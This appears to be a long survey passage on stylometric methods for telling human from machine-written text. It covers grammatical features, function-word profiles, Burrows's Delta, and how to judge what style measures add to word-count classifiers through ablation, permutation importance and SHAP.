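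Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, measured dependency length, adjusted for sentence length, in conversations, coding sessions and essays from 14 models. Nine of the models were at or near the frontier, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In conversation, most of these nine had longer dependencies than the human reference, stacked more nouns (as in "horror movie soundtrack generator") and more often left out "that" (as in "the house the contractors built"). However, the human reference was film and television subtitles, and screen dialogue differs from the way people write to a chatbot.

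To separate style from content, Clark and colleagues also translated each machine sentence into Japanese and back. This keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording, so if a feature becomes rarer, the content did not require it. Dependencies became shorter in the conversations and coding sessions but stayed the same or grew slightly longer in the essays, so the evidence that long dependencies are part of models' style comes mostly from long exchanges.

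The researchers suspect that training models to solve problems in few tokens encourages dense grammar. When they penalized a model for length during training, it learned to choose the shorter of two equivalent constructions, including some constructions it had not seen in that training. Further training doesn't always make grammar denser. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features.

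*Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) found that human texts had the highest syntactic diversity on average. Yet their part-of-speech labels also had a relatively high compression ratio, which usually indicates repetition, so the two measures conflicted.

Parse depth and sentence length seem less useful for detection than vocabulary measures. Shan and colleagues ranked their 14 measures by how much accuracy depended on each in 14 tests with different models and kinds of text. Entropy and lexical diversity ranked highest. The share of punctuation was moderately useful but less consistent, while mean sentence length, parse depth and Gunning Fog were neither important nor consistent.

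### Which constructions do models overuse?

Counting particular constructions has given clearer results than measuring overall complexity. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Brown and colleagues (2024) gave six models roughly the first 500 words of each human text and asked for the next 500 in the same style, so that they could compare each continuation with what the human author wrote next. After removing texts for which any model gave an unusable answer, they had 8,290 texts in one collection and 9,615 in another, covering academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs and scripts.

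They counted 66 features from the work of the linguist Douglas Biber, who studied how grammar varies between kinds of text, and converted each count to a rate per 1,000 words. The table gives some of the rates in the first collection, with the models' rates shown as multiples of the human rate.

| Construction | Example | Human rate per 1,000 words | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | Llama 3 70B, base |
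|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "Smiling, she left" | 1.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Relative clause with "that" as subject | "the dog that barked" | 2.1 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Nominalisation | "development" | 14.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Two words or phrases joined | "salt and pepper" | 6.1 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Two clauses joined | "I called, and she came" | 12.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
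| Passive without an agent | "the road was closed" | 7.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The base model, trained only to continue text, stays close to the human rates. The instruction-tuned version of the same model differs more, mostly because it uses a dense, noun-heavy style that is even stronger in GPT-4o. Model size made little difference. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a similar change, with 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives in essays people wrote with a language model than in essays people wrote themselves.

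Participial clauses are rare, even though GPT-4o uses them 5.3 times as often as human authors. In 500 words, a human author would use about one and GPT-4o four or five, so the count in a single text can easily mislead. Combining the features works much better. A random forest using all 66 distinguished human text from the output of any one model with 93% to 98% accuracy in most tests. For the base models, a plain weighted sum of the features reached only about 75%. The random forest, which can use combinations of features, did far better, so base models seem to differ from people more in how features occur together than in how often any one feature occurs.

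Reinhart and colleagues did not test these features against word counts, and some of the features overlap with word counts. Their software identifies nominalisations by endings such as "-tion" and "-ment", which a classifier that counts character sequences could learn by itself. The accuracy of their trained classifiers also fell to between 51% and 71% on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) used a similar design on British English and Czech, with 16 models. It examined groups of features that tend to occur together, rather than each feature separately. For example, past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns are both common in stories, so they contribute to a "narrative" score. Biber's system has six such scores for English, which he called dimensions.

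A human author's style also drifts within a text, so the researchers needed a baseline. They measured a model's shift on each dimension as

mean of (human continuation − model continuation) ÷ standard error of (second half − first half of the human text).

The standard error here measures the uncertainty in an average, so it shrinks as the number of texts grows. With 400 texts, a shift of 20 standard errors equals one standard deviation of the variation among individual texts, so the large numbers in this benchmark reflect smaller differences than they appear to.

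Most models shifted from conversational towards informational writing, and nearly all named things more explicitly where the human author relied on the situation. They imitated narrative style well. The base version of Llama 3.1 was the best match overall, with a total shift about the same as the normal drift between the two halves of a human text. Shifts in Czech were much larger. Sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, had no systematic effect, but adding ChatGPT's long standard instructions changed GPT-3.5's style considerably.

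These results help explain why studies seem to disagree about whether people or models use more participial clauses. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) found 1,736 in a sample of 25,000 sentences by *New York Times* journalists, and an average of 1,116 in samples of the same size from six models. But these were older models without instruction tuning, and the human sentences were longer, which leaves more room for an extra clause. When Gude and colleagues repeated the analysis with newer, instruction-tuned models, participial phrases such as "killing all on board" were among the constructions typical of the models.

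Both studies used a hand-built grammar of English with about 300 types of construction. Zamaraeva and colleagues measured variety as the entropy of these types, which was higher in the journalists' text (3.34) than in any model's (3.22 to 3.28). The newer models in the follow-up wrote even less varied text, partly because they avoided names, dates and measurements. The earlier study also compared 12 individual journalists, who differed more from one another than from the models. In this respect a model resembles an average journalist, so writers with unremarkable grammar may be the hardest to distinguish from a machine.

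These differences can change. In the reading list *llm style*, Reinhart describes work by Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko in which further training on tweets greatly reduced the differences between human and machine tweets on Biber's features.

### What parsing errors do

Counting punctuation marks takes almost no linguistic software. Measuring sentence length and readability requires a sentence splitter, counting part-of-speech sequences requires a tagger, and measuring parse-tree depth, dependency length and most grammatical constructions requires a parser.

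Parser mistakes that are random and equally common on human and machine text blur real differences. Mistakes that are more common on one kind of text are more serious, because they can create a difference that isn't there. A parser will make more mistakes on a blog post with typos and missing commas than on a chatbot's tidy paragraph, and the resulting odd parse trees may look like a habit of human sentence structure. A detector can benefit from these mistakes as long as people write untidily, but it would fail on a careful writer.

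One of the collections that Reinhart and colleagues used is missing ten words from every 200 for copyright reasons, which leaves broken sentences. They built their other collection from complete texts, and classifiers trained on one usually worked nearly as well on the other. Clark and colleagues used a parser to find candidates for two of their features and a separate classifier to check those candidates. The hand-built grammar in the news studies gives no analysis for sentences its rules don't allow. It covers about 94% of well-edited English, so it suits newspapers much better than forum posts.

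### Scientific papers before and after ChatGPT

Most of these studies compare human text with text that a model wrote. Miletić and Falk examined the more common case of researchers using a model to improve their own writing. Their main collection has 37,760 papers on language technology, 20,259 from 2020 to 2022 and 17,501 from July 2023 to the end of 2024. Because nobody knows which of the later papers had help from a model, they made a second collection by having GPT-3.5 revise 3,000 passages from 2022 papers, each with a prompt of the kind that colleagues said they used.

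The study started with around 1,000 features and kept 24 after removing those that were redundant or inconsistent in the real papers. The 24 covered grammar, punctuation, vocabulary, emotion and word difficulty. A logistic regression then used them to classify five-sentence passages as coming from the earlier or the later period. Its AUC was 0.65, and its pseudo-R², which measures how much the features improve on knowing only how common each class is, was 5.6%. A weak result was to be expected, since many of the later passages were presumably written without a model's help.

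For the 3,000 pairs, the researchers used a mixed-effects model, a logistic regression that also adjusts for the paper each passage came from, because both versions share an author and a topic. The features explained 29% of the variance, a substantial share for 24 features chosen using other data. But this measures how well the model fits these pairs, not how accurately it would classify new texts.

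Dependency and punctuation features were among the most important in both collections. The revised passages had more adverbial clauses (such as "when the data are noisy"), more negations and more commas. The originals had more conjunctions, compounds and brackets. Some of these differences may have little to do with style, because GPT-3.5 often deleted references when it revised a passage, and references in scientific papers are usually in brackets.

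The result for stopwords, very common words such as "the" and "of", is harder to interpret. They were the strongest predictor in the real papers, where they became more frequent after ChatGPT's release. But in the controlled pairs, the revised passages had fewer of them. The kind of revision GPT-3.5 made therefore can't explain the increase in real papers, though other models, changes in topic or changes in how people write might explain it.

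The vocabulary results were also mixed. Revised passages tended to score lower on Simpson's D (the chance that two randomly picked words differ) and used a narrower range of verbs, but their entropy was higher. The study's finding that revised text is less diverse therefore depends on the choice of measure.

Miletić and Falk analysed individual words separately and did not add the 24 features to a classifier that used word counts. Word counts would have given such a classifier plenty of evidence, because "utilize" was about seven times as frequent in the revised passages as in the originals, and "enhance" was six to seven times as frequent.

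## Do function words separate machine from human writing?

Function words are grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "but". People and models use them at different rates, and several studies have correctly classified most texts as human or machine-written using little else. But these rates are calculated from word counts, so a classifier that uses word statistics may already include them.

### Why authorship studies count small words

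Alexander Hamilton and James Madison, the two possible authors of the 12 disputed *Federalist Papers*, wrote in very similar styles. *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963) reports an earlier count in which Hamilton's sentences averaged 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59. Some individual words separated the two much better. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per 1,000 words and Madison about once per 6,000, so a 2,000-word essay without "upon" points strongly to Madison.

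Most words are less helpful because their rates depend on the topic. Either man would use "war" often in an essay about the army and rarely in one about voting. Mosteller and Wallace called such words contextual and looked for words with steadier rates. They found them mainly among articles, prepositions and conjunctions, which also appear often enough to be counted in a short essay.

Their main analysis used 30 words. To their surprise, a group of very common words, including "to", "of" and "by", provided more evidence than "upon", the best single word. The evidence favoured Madison for all 12 essays. The odds for the weakest case were about 80 to 1, after being reduced to allow for the method's simplifying assumptions.

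However, function words do depend somewhat on topic. Mosteller and Wallace warned that pronouns and auxiliary verbs are "dangerously contextual" and that researchers should check the other function words for this too. A personal story uses "I" and "was" more than a manual does, whether a person or a machine writes it.

### How Burrows's Delta works

In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows proposed a general measure of the distance between texts, now called Burrows's Delta. He demonstrated it on verse by 25 poets of the English Restoration, using their 150 most frequent words, as *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'* recounts. It is still a standard method, and *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) is a recent example of its use. The calculation has four steps:

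1. List the n most frequent words in the whole collection. Most of the words at the top of the list are function words.
2. Calculate the rate of each word in each text.
3. Standardise each word's rates across the collection. The results are called z-scores.
4. For any two texts, average the absolute differences between their z-scores.

The formula is Delta = Σ |z(A) − z(B)| ÷ n, where the sum runs over the n words and z(A) and z(B) are a word's z-scores in texts A and B. Using z-scores stops the most common words from dominating. Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2015) found in *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution* that words outside the top 100 or so contribute almost nothing without z-scores.

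The table shows invented rates per 1,000 words for three words, with z-scores in brackets. A person wrote text A, a model wrote text B, and the author of text C is unknown.

| Word | Mean | Standard deviation | Text A | Text B | Text C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 55 (−0.5) | 65 (+0.5) | 61 (+0.1) |
| and | 30 | 5 | 28 (−0.4) | 40 (+2.0) | 32 (+0.4) |
| not | 6 | 2 | 7 (+0.5) | 3 (−1.5) | 5 (−0.5) |

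The Delta between C and A is (0.6 + 0.8 + 1.0) ÷ 3 = 0.80, and between C and B it is (0.4 + 1.6 + 1.0) ÷ 3 = 1.00. By this measure, C is closer to the human text.

Cosine Delta, a later variant, gives the opposite answer. It treats each text's z-scores as an arrow from the origin and measures the angle between two arrows. The cosine of the angle is

Σ z(A) × z(B) ÷ (√Σ z(A)² × √Σ z(B)²).

For C and B the cosine is 1.6 ÷ (0.65 × 2.55) = 0.97, an angle of 14 degrees. For C and A it is −0.87, an angle of 151 degrees. Like B, C has more "and" and less "not" than average, but its deviations are smaller. Cosine Delta compares only the pattern of the deviations, not their size.

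Ignoring the degree seems to help with novels. Evert and colleagues grouped 75 novels by 25 authors in each of three languages, and Cosine Delta consistently did best. It scored above 0.9 over a wide range of word-list lengths on the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect one.

### ChatGPT's essays and encyclopedia entries

In *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-3.5 write on the same topics as 50 essays by college students and the openings of 50 Wikipedia articles. They used two different prompts, which gave four machine sets of 50 texts each. The human texts averaged about 1,200 words and the machine texts about 800.

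The researchers measured the rates of 27 function words, each of which occurred at least twice per 1,000 words on average. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of these rates that vary most from text to text. The sums are called dimension 1, dimension 2 and so on, from most to least variable. The analysis doesn't use authorship labels, so a difference between people and ChatGPT on these dimensions can't come from fitting those labels.

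Dimension 1 separated machine from human writing. Texts scored high on it if they often used "not", "that", "be", "this", "is" and "they", and low if they often used "and". For the longer ChatGPT texts, the AUC was about 0.92, calculated from the study's reported rank statistic.

However, the same dimension separated human essays from human Wikipedia articles even better, with an AUC of 0.98. It therefore reflects the kind of writing at least as much as whether a person or a machine wrote it. Both kinds of ChatGPT text were closer to the human Wikipedia articles than to the human essays, so a detector that relied on this dimension would tend to mistake encyclopedic human writing for machine text. Nine of the 27 words are pronouns or auxiliary verbs, the kinds that Mosteller and Wallace warned about.

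Dentella and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT adapts its style to the kind of text less than people do, but the size of this effect depends heavily on the prompt. When the prompts asked for 1,000 words and told ChatGPT to "pretend to be a college student" for the essays, dimension 1 could not separate its essays from its encyclopedia entries (AUC 0.52). With plainer prompts, dimension 1 separated them well (0.93), though less well than it separated the two human sets. The study tested only one model, which is now several generations old.

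*Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing* (O'Sullivan, 2025) applied Burrows's Delta to short stories, using the 100 most frequent words. The collection had 250 stories by paid online volunteers and 130 by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, all written from the same two prompts. Each model's stories formed a tight cluster, while the human stories were more spread out. A few GPT-3.5 stories fell among the human ones.

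The wider spread of the human stories is to be expected, since many people wrote them and only three models wrote the rest. Dentella and colleagues found about as much variation within ChatGPT's sets as within the human ones. O'Sullivan also gives no error rate, and the prompts asked for stories of only 150 to 500 words, which is too short to measure the rates of most words precisely. He warns against using the method to accuse students, whose style changes as they learn and from one assignment to the next.

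### Imitations of Russian diaries

A model that imitates a particular writer should be harder to detect. Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Trigram–Cosine Stylometric Delta*, tested this with eleven sets of 500 Russian diary entries. Three sets were human: one by the writer Mikhail Prishvin, one by 20 randomly chosen authors, and one of work diaries by more than a hundred people. Chatbots wrote another four, imitating Prishvin after seeing two of his entries. Versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, wrote the last four after further training on the human diaries.

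They cut each set to 6,000 tokens, measured the 1,000 most frequent words or runs of words, and grouped the sets by distance. For comparison, they trained a neural classifier.

| Method | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| Burrows's Delta, single words | 0.53 |
| Cosine Delta, single words | 0.12 |
| Cosine Delta, runs of three words | 0.70 |
| Neural classifier | 0.28 |

Burrows's Delta with single words easily picked out the chatbots' imitations but could not distinguish one of the further-trained models from Prishvin's own writing. Cosine Delta with runs of three words separated all the human sets from all the machine sets. It did the same on a second collection, with text from 13 other models, when the researchers pooled each model's output into one long text.

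These scores are not very reliable because there were only eleven items to group, so moving one of them changes the index considerably. That may be why Cosine Delta did so badly on single words here when it did so well on novels. The comparison with the neural classifier is also unequal, because the classifier labelled each entry separately, while Delta used 6,000 tokens from each source. The results show that Delta can recognise a large body of machine text, but they don't show that it can classify a single diary entry.

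The best method also relied less on function words themselves. Many of the useful runs of words were grammatical phrases such as "о том, что" ("about the fact that"), but a three-word run is an ordinary n-gram.

### Retellings of French novels

Pawłowski and Walkowiak (2026), in *Stylometric Approach to AI-generated Texts*, judged texts one at a time. They took 744 passages from twentieth-century French-language fiction by 22 authors. Five models each summarised the passages in 500 words, then wrote a new story of about 2,500 words from each summary in the original author's style. This produced 3,255 machine texts.

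The researchers represented each text by the TF-IDF weights of the n most frequent words and classified it by its five nearest neighbours. In one test, they classified texts as written by a person or a model. In another, they assigned each text to one of the 22 authors, counting the result for a machine text as correct if it was the author the text was meant to imitate.

| Number of words used | Human or machine | Author, human texts | Author, machine texts |
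|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82.7% | 21.1% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 96.9% | 73.4% | 29.4% |
| 1,000 | 94.0% | 87.4% | 67.8% |
| 5,000 | 88.8% | 89.0% | 86.0% |

Machine texts make up 81.4% of the collection, so always answering "machine" would be almost as accurate as using five words. Using 100 words is much more accurate but still produces about 126 errors. If all of those were human texts, the false positive rate would be 17%. The paper does not report how many were.

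Accuracy in telling human from machine writing peaks with a list of 100 words, most of which would be function words, and falls with longer lists. Rarer words can still contain useful evidence, but a nearest-neighbour method cannot learn which words matter, so thousands of topic words can outweigh the few that distinguish people from models. A trained classifier might not have this problem.

The last column shows that the machine texts partly keep the grouping of their source texts. With 5,000 words, the method matched 86% of them to the right source author. Much of this probably reflects content rather than style, because the passages came in groups of about ten per novel. Retellings of the same novel could share names, places and events, and a retelling's nearest neighbour could even be another model's version of the same passage. With only 100 words, the figure is 29%, still several times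 the rate expected from guessing among 22 authors. Some of the author's style may survive in the retelling, or the method may be detecting something simpler, such as whether the narrator says "je" ("I").

The prompt affected these texts as well. Many stories came out too short, so the researchers asked the models to lengthen them. The resulting stories clustered separately from those that were long enough the first time.

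### One ratio or many rates?

Delta and principal component analysis use a profile, a separate rate for each function word. Many detectors instead use a single ratio, the share of all words that are function words. This equals one minus lexical density if the same word list defines both. The ratio stays the same when increases in some function words offset decreases in others. In the Delta example, the three words occur 90 times per 1,000 words in text A. A text with rates of 53, 34 and 3 has the same total, but its Delta from A is 1.13, farther from A than text C is.

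*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for both a function-word profile and lexical density on the same texts, the papers of a large conference on human-computer interaction. A logistic regression trained on a profile of 157 function words distinguished papers from 2021–2023 from papers from 2024–2026 with an AUC of 0.864. The difference in lexical density between the two periods corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76. Lexical density kept a fair amount of the signal in these papers, but the profile was clearly better.

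The test separates papers by date, not by whether a model helped write them. The same method could barely separate 2011–2013 papers from 2014–2016 papers (0.581), so the recent change is unusual, but language models are only one possible cause. Word length began to rise in about 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and the conference also grew rapidly.

Studies also disagree on whether the ratio is higher or lower in machine text. Dentella and colleagues found fewer function words in ChatGPT's texts, while *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) cites earlier work that found fewer content words in machine text. Findings on real papers conflict too. Miletić and Falk found that very common words became more frequent in language-technology papers after ChatGPT's release, but Kosch and colleagues found that function words fell from 41.6% to 38.6% of the text in the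 papers they studied.

The rates of individual words help explain such conflicts. ChatGPT used most function words less often than people did but used "and" more often. In the conference papers, "across", "into" and "while" were among the words most typical of the later period, and "of", "a" and "is" were among the least typical. Kosch and colleagues attribute the fall in "of" to a denser style, in which "the safety of patients" becomes "patient safety". Whether the ratio of function words rises or falls depends on which of these changes is larger. The ratio may also add little to a detector that has other evidence, since removing function-word and marker-word ratios made almost no difference in one ablation test.

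### Do function words go beyond word statistics?

Function words generally don't separate machine from human writing. A function-word profile is a set of word frequencies, which a classifier that counts every word already has. If the classifier uses a weighted sum of word rates, it can also reproduce the ratio of function words to all words by giving every function word the same weight and every other word a weight of zero.

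The exception is a classifier that excludes function words. Some systems delete very common words before counting, and basic TF-IDF gives no weight to words that appear in every text. Adding function words to such a system could improve it a great deal, but so would keeping them in the original counts. Scaling can have a similar effect. If a classifier uses raw rates, differences in the rate of "not" may be too small to affect its decisions. Adding standardised rates could then help, even though the raw rates already contain the same information.

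Content words also carry style. The nominalisations that GPT-4o overused in Reinhart and colleagues' tests, for example, are content words. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on the books of eight novelists and tested whether each model predicted its own author's unseen work better than the other authors' work. With the full text, the models did so for all eight authors. They reliably learned the patterns of five authors when a placeholder replaced every content word, and of six when it replaced every function word.

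Kosch and colleagues got a similar result when classifying papers by date. The 300 most frequent content words gave an AUC of 0.857, almost the same as the function words. But a change of subject affects function words less, so they help show that a difference is not only about topic.

### Hedges, linking words and first-person pronouns

Detectors often include the rates of hedges ("may", "likely"), linking words ("however", "therefore") and first-person pronouns. Software usually counts these from fixed lists, so each rate is also a sum of word frequencies. Because the lists ignore context, the software counts a hedge inside a quotation as the author's own and, in lowercased text, counts the month of May as a hedge.

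Kosch and colleagues found small differences between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026. The AUC for hedges was 0.51, no better than guessing. Boosters, which strengthen a claim ("clearly"), became slightly more common and first-person words slightly less common, each with an AUC of about 0.61. Five common linking words stayed level or declined between 2021–2022 and 2024.

First-person pronouns may be more useful in other kinds of writing. *Large Language Models Penetration in Scholarly Writing and Peer Review* (2025) found that human reviewers, unlike GPT-4o, often gave opinions in the first person. But pronoun use also depends on the task, and a user can easily ask a model to write in the first person.

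Lists of words that seem typical of models can go out of date quickly. In the conference papers, "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 by 2026.

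## What does it mean for a style measure to add information beyond words?

The share of function words is one of several style measures that a classifier can work out from word counts. Information theory gives an exact way to identify the others, but it doesn't settle whether adding such a measure helps in practice, because a real classifier may fail to use information that its inputs contain.

### The question in bits

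Let Y be the author class (person or model), W the word statistics of a text, and S a style measure. The entropy H(Y | W) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once W is known. With two equally common classes, it is 1 bit if the words reveal nothing about the author and 0 if they always give the author away. The information that S adds is the further fall in uncertainty:

I(Y; S | W) = H(Y | W) − H(Y | W, S)

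The information a style measure S adds beyond the words W is the conditional mutual information between S and the text's source Y (human or machine), given W. If the words leave 0.40 bits of uncertainty about the source, and the words plus the variation in sentence length leave 0.35, then that variation adds 0.05 bits.

How well S separates the classes by itself differs from how much it adds to the words. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with two small examples. In one, a feature is a noisy copy of another, so it predicts the outcome well but adds nothing once the original is known. In the other, two features predict the outcome perfectly when combined, though neither is any use alone. The second case could also arise in detection. Suppose machines write longer sentences than people in emails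 but shorter ones in essays, and a collection contains equal numbers of emails and essays. Sentence length alone would not help identify machine-generated text, but it would become useful once the words had been used to tell emails from essays.

### Why a function of the counts adds nothing in theory

The type-token ratio (TTR) depends only on word counts, so learning its value removes no uncertainty once all the counts are known. H(Y | W, S) therefore equals H(Y | W), and I(Y; S | W) is zero. This holds for every S that is a function of W, however complicated the formula. It is a case of the data processing inequality, under which no calculation on data can add information to it.

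But the argument assumes an ideal classifier that can carry out any calculation and has access to the true probabilities. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages, which in theory contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. The paper therefore defines information relative to a family of models, V, and by that definition a calculation such as decryption can create usable information.

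Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the definition to information beyond a baseline. For a style measure it becomes

I_V(S → Y | W) = H_V(Y | W) − H_V(Y | W, S),

where H_V is the lowest average log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class) that any model in V can reach with those inputs. The answer depends on V. The same measure can add usable information to a logistic regression and none to a more flexible model.

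A linear classifier can't calculate lexical diversity from word counts. Suppose one text is "red" ten times, another is "blue" ten times, and a third has five of each. Whatever weights the classifier gives the two words, its score for the mixed text is halfway between its scores for the other two, so it can never score the most varied text above both of the others. It could if it also had the type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words) as an input.

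A style measure may also help because training data are limited. With 2,000 training texts and 20,000 different words, a classifier has to estimate 20,000 weights, many of them for words that occur in only a few texts. The type-token ratio needs only one weight, and it combines evidence from all the words, including words that never occurred in training. If this is why it helps, the gain should shrink as the training set grows.

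The usual TF-IDF features also discard information. PAN's baseline keeps only a thousand n-grams, so most of the words that occur once in a text are missing. Common software also rescales each text's weights so that long and short texts are comparable. After rescaling, a text and the same text written twice have identical single-word features, even though the doubled text has half the TTR. The TTR is then no longer a function of W, so I(Y; S | W) can be above zero even for an ideal classifier. Some of that gain may just be information about length, which the rescaling removed.

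### Which measures go beyond counts?

The table sorts the main measures by the least that a classifier would need to see in order to calculate them.

| Input needed | Measures |
|---|---|
| Counts of all single words | TTR, root TTR, log TTR, hapax share, word entropy, Yule's K, HD-D, uneven use of words ("burstiness" in one sense); rates of function words, hedges and first-person pronouns; mean word length; text length |
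| Counts of words and punctuation marks | Punctuation rates; roughly, mean sentence length and readability scores |
| Counts of all two-word and three-word runs | Repeated bigrams and trigrams |
| Word order over longer stretches | Moving-average TTR, MTLD, clustering of rare words, variation in sentence length |
| Word order and a parser | Parse-tree depth, dependency length, most grammatical constructions |

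Mean sentence length is only approximate in the second row because full stops also occur in abbreviations and are often missing from lists. N-grams recover part of the last two rows. If punctuation marks count as tokens, a run of four tokens is enough to identify a two-word sentence such as "Nobody spoke", because the run includes the full stop on either side. A comma followed by a word ending in "-ing" is a fair sign of a participial clause. But runs of four tokens can't show how a 30-word sentence is built, or whether a word recurs 40 words later.

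Most of the measures in published detectors fall in the upper rows. Shan and colleagues used 14 measures, and counts of words and punctuation marks are enough to calculate all of them except parse depth, at least roughly. Skurla and colleagues added 26 measures to a detector, and all but three follow from counts of words, punctuation marks and short runs. The exceptions are the clustering of rare words and two versions of variation in sentence length.

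A measure in a lower row isn't necessarily useful. Moving-average TTR needs word order and HD-D doesn't, but both estimate vocabulary variety in a sample of fixed size, so moving-average TTR may add very little to HD-D. The sorting also depends on the baseline. Every measure in the table is a function of the full text, so in theory none adds anything to an ideal network that takes the full text as input.

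### Training with and without the measures

The most direct test is to train one classifier on W and another on W and S, then measure how much the score improves. Ewald and colleagues explain that if the score is log loss and both classifiers are the best possible, the improvement equals the conditional mutual information. Real classifiers are never the best possible, so the result estimates the information usable by one kind of classifier with one amount of training data. Accuracy is a coarser score than log loss because it doesn't change when a probability moves from 0.6 to 0.9.

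The second classifier needs the baseline features as well as S. Training it on S alone is a common mistake, and Hewitt and colleagues point out that features which capture only what the baseline misses would then look worse than the baseline. They studied how much the layers of ELMo, an older language network, reveal about parts of speech beyond what the words themselves reveal. For the second layer, the estimate was 0.16 bits from subtracting the scores of separate classifiers and 0.20 bits from their method, which gives the baseline to both classifiers. Similarly, 14 style measures that score lower on their own than 10,000 n-grams could still improve a classifier that has the n-grams.

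### Ablation and correlated measures

Ablation tests a feature by removing it from the full classifier and retraining. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) defines the feature's importance as the average loss on test texts without it minus the average loss with it. This fairly measures what the feature adds to all the others, but is easy to misread when features overlap.

Suppose a collection has 50 human and 50 machine texts, and that TTR and entropy are both high in 40 of the machine texts and 10 of the human ones, and both low in the rest. A classifier that labels a text as machine-written when the values are high is right 80% of the time. Removing either measure leaves accuracy at 80%, because the other is high in the same texts. Someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, but removing both lowers accuracy to 50%.

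*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) describes the same problem in general terms, and Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, call it "correlation distortion". The remedy is to remove related measures as a group. The groups still have to be chosen carefully, because if entropy and lexical diversity were in different groups, entropy could hide the value of lexical diversity.

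### Permutation importance

Permutation importance avoids retraining the classifier. The researcher shuffles one measure's values among the test texts and records how much worse the existing classifier does. The table shows the results of this and other tests on the same 100 texts, with importance given as the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Test | TTR | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one and retrain | 0 | 0 |
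| Shuffle one, if the classifier weights both equally | 15 | 15 |
| Shuffle one, if the classifier uses only the TTR | 30 | 0 |
| Shapley share of the gain in accuracy | 15 | 15 |

In the second row, shuffling the TTR makes it contradict entropy in half the texts. The classifier's accuracy on those texts falls from 80% to chance, or 50%, so its overall accuracy is 65%. In the third row, the classifier happened to rely on the TTR during training, so entropy looks worthless even though it would have worked equally well.

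Shuffling also produces combinations of values that no text could have. A text with a mean sentence length of 30 words can't have a Flesch-Kincaid grade below 7.9, because every word has at least one syllable, but shuffling can pair that length with a grade of 3. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, attribute many misleading results to such impossible combinations, which the classifier has learned nothing about. In one of their simulations, five features had the same effect on the outcome, and two were strongly correlated with each other. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature whose effect was 20% larger. Linear models ranked the features correctly.

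Permutation importance can also understate how much a feature matters. In scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a random forest classifies breast tumours with about 97% accuracy, yet none of its features appears important, because when one is shuffled, the others still contain nearly the same information. One fix is conditional shuffling, which replaces a value only with one that is plausible given the text's other features.

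Skurla and colleagues ran both tests on one detector. Shuffling the lexical-diversity measures lowered macro F1 by 0.035 on average, while removing them and retraining lowered it by 0.012. The second figure is closer to what the measures add, since a developer who dropped them would retrain the classifier.

Shan and colleagues describe retraining the classifier after each shuffle, which should behave much like ablation, but their figures look more like shuffling without retraining. In the shortest quarter of their texts, shuffling lexical diversity lowered accuracy by 45 points, from 93% to 48%, whereas a classifier retrained with 13 intact measures should do better than guessing. If they didn't retrain, the figures show how heavily the classifier relied on the TTR and probably overstate how much accuracy it would lose without that measure.

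### SHAP values

A feature's Shapley value, the basis of SHAP, is its average contribution over all the orders in which features could be added to the classifier. In the example, whichever of TTR and entropy is added first contributes 30 points and the other contributes none, so each has a Shapley value of 15. Yet a developer who dropped only one of them would lose no points.

Adding more versions of the same measure makes each look weaker. Verdinelli and Wasserman show that when several features are identical and only one affects the outcome, each gets an equal share of the credit, or a tenth if there are ten. In another of their examples, a feature that doesn't affect the outcome gets a large value because it is perfectly correlated with features that do.

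Another limitation of the SHAP plots in most detection papers is that they don't show whether a measure made the detector more accurate. SHAP divides the classifier's predictions among its input features, and Ewald and colleagues note that the calculation ignores the true labels. A measure that often makes a detector confidently wrong can therefore have a large SHAP value. The plots are still good for explaining why a detector flagged a text.

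### When length passes for style

Boosted trees have their own importance scores, typically the number of times the trees split on a feature or the total improvement from those splits. Hooker and Mentch mention that these scores can favour features with many possible split points. For example, word count may take hundreds of values in a collection, whereas the count of "delve" is nearly always 0 or 1.

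In *Robust detection of AI-generated text using stylometric-semantic modeling*, Tasnim and Khondoker (2026) trained a LightGBM classifier on style measures combined with learned representations of meaning. Style measures made up less than 1% of the features but dominated the importance ranking. Word count ranked first, with an importance score of 646.

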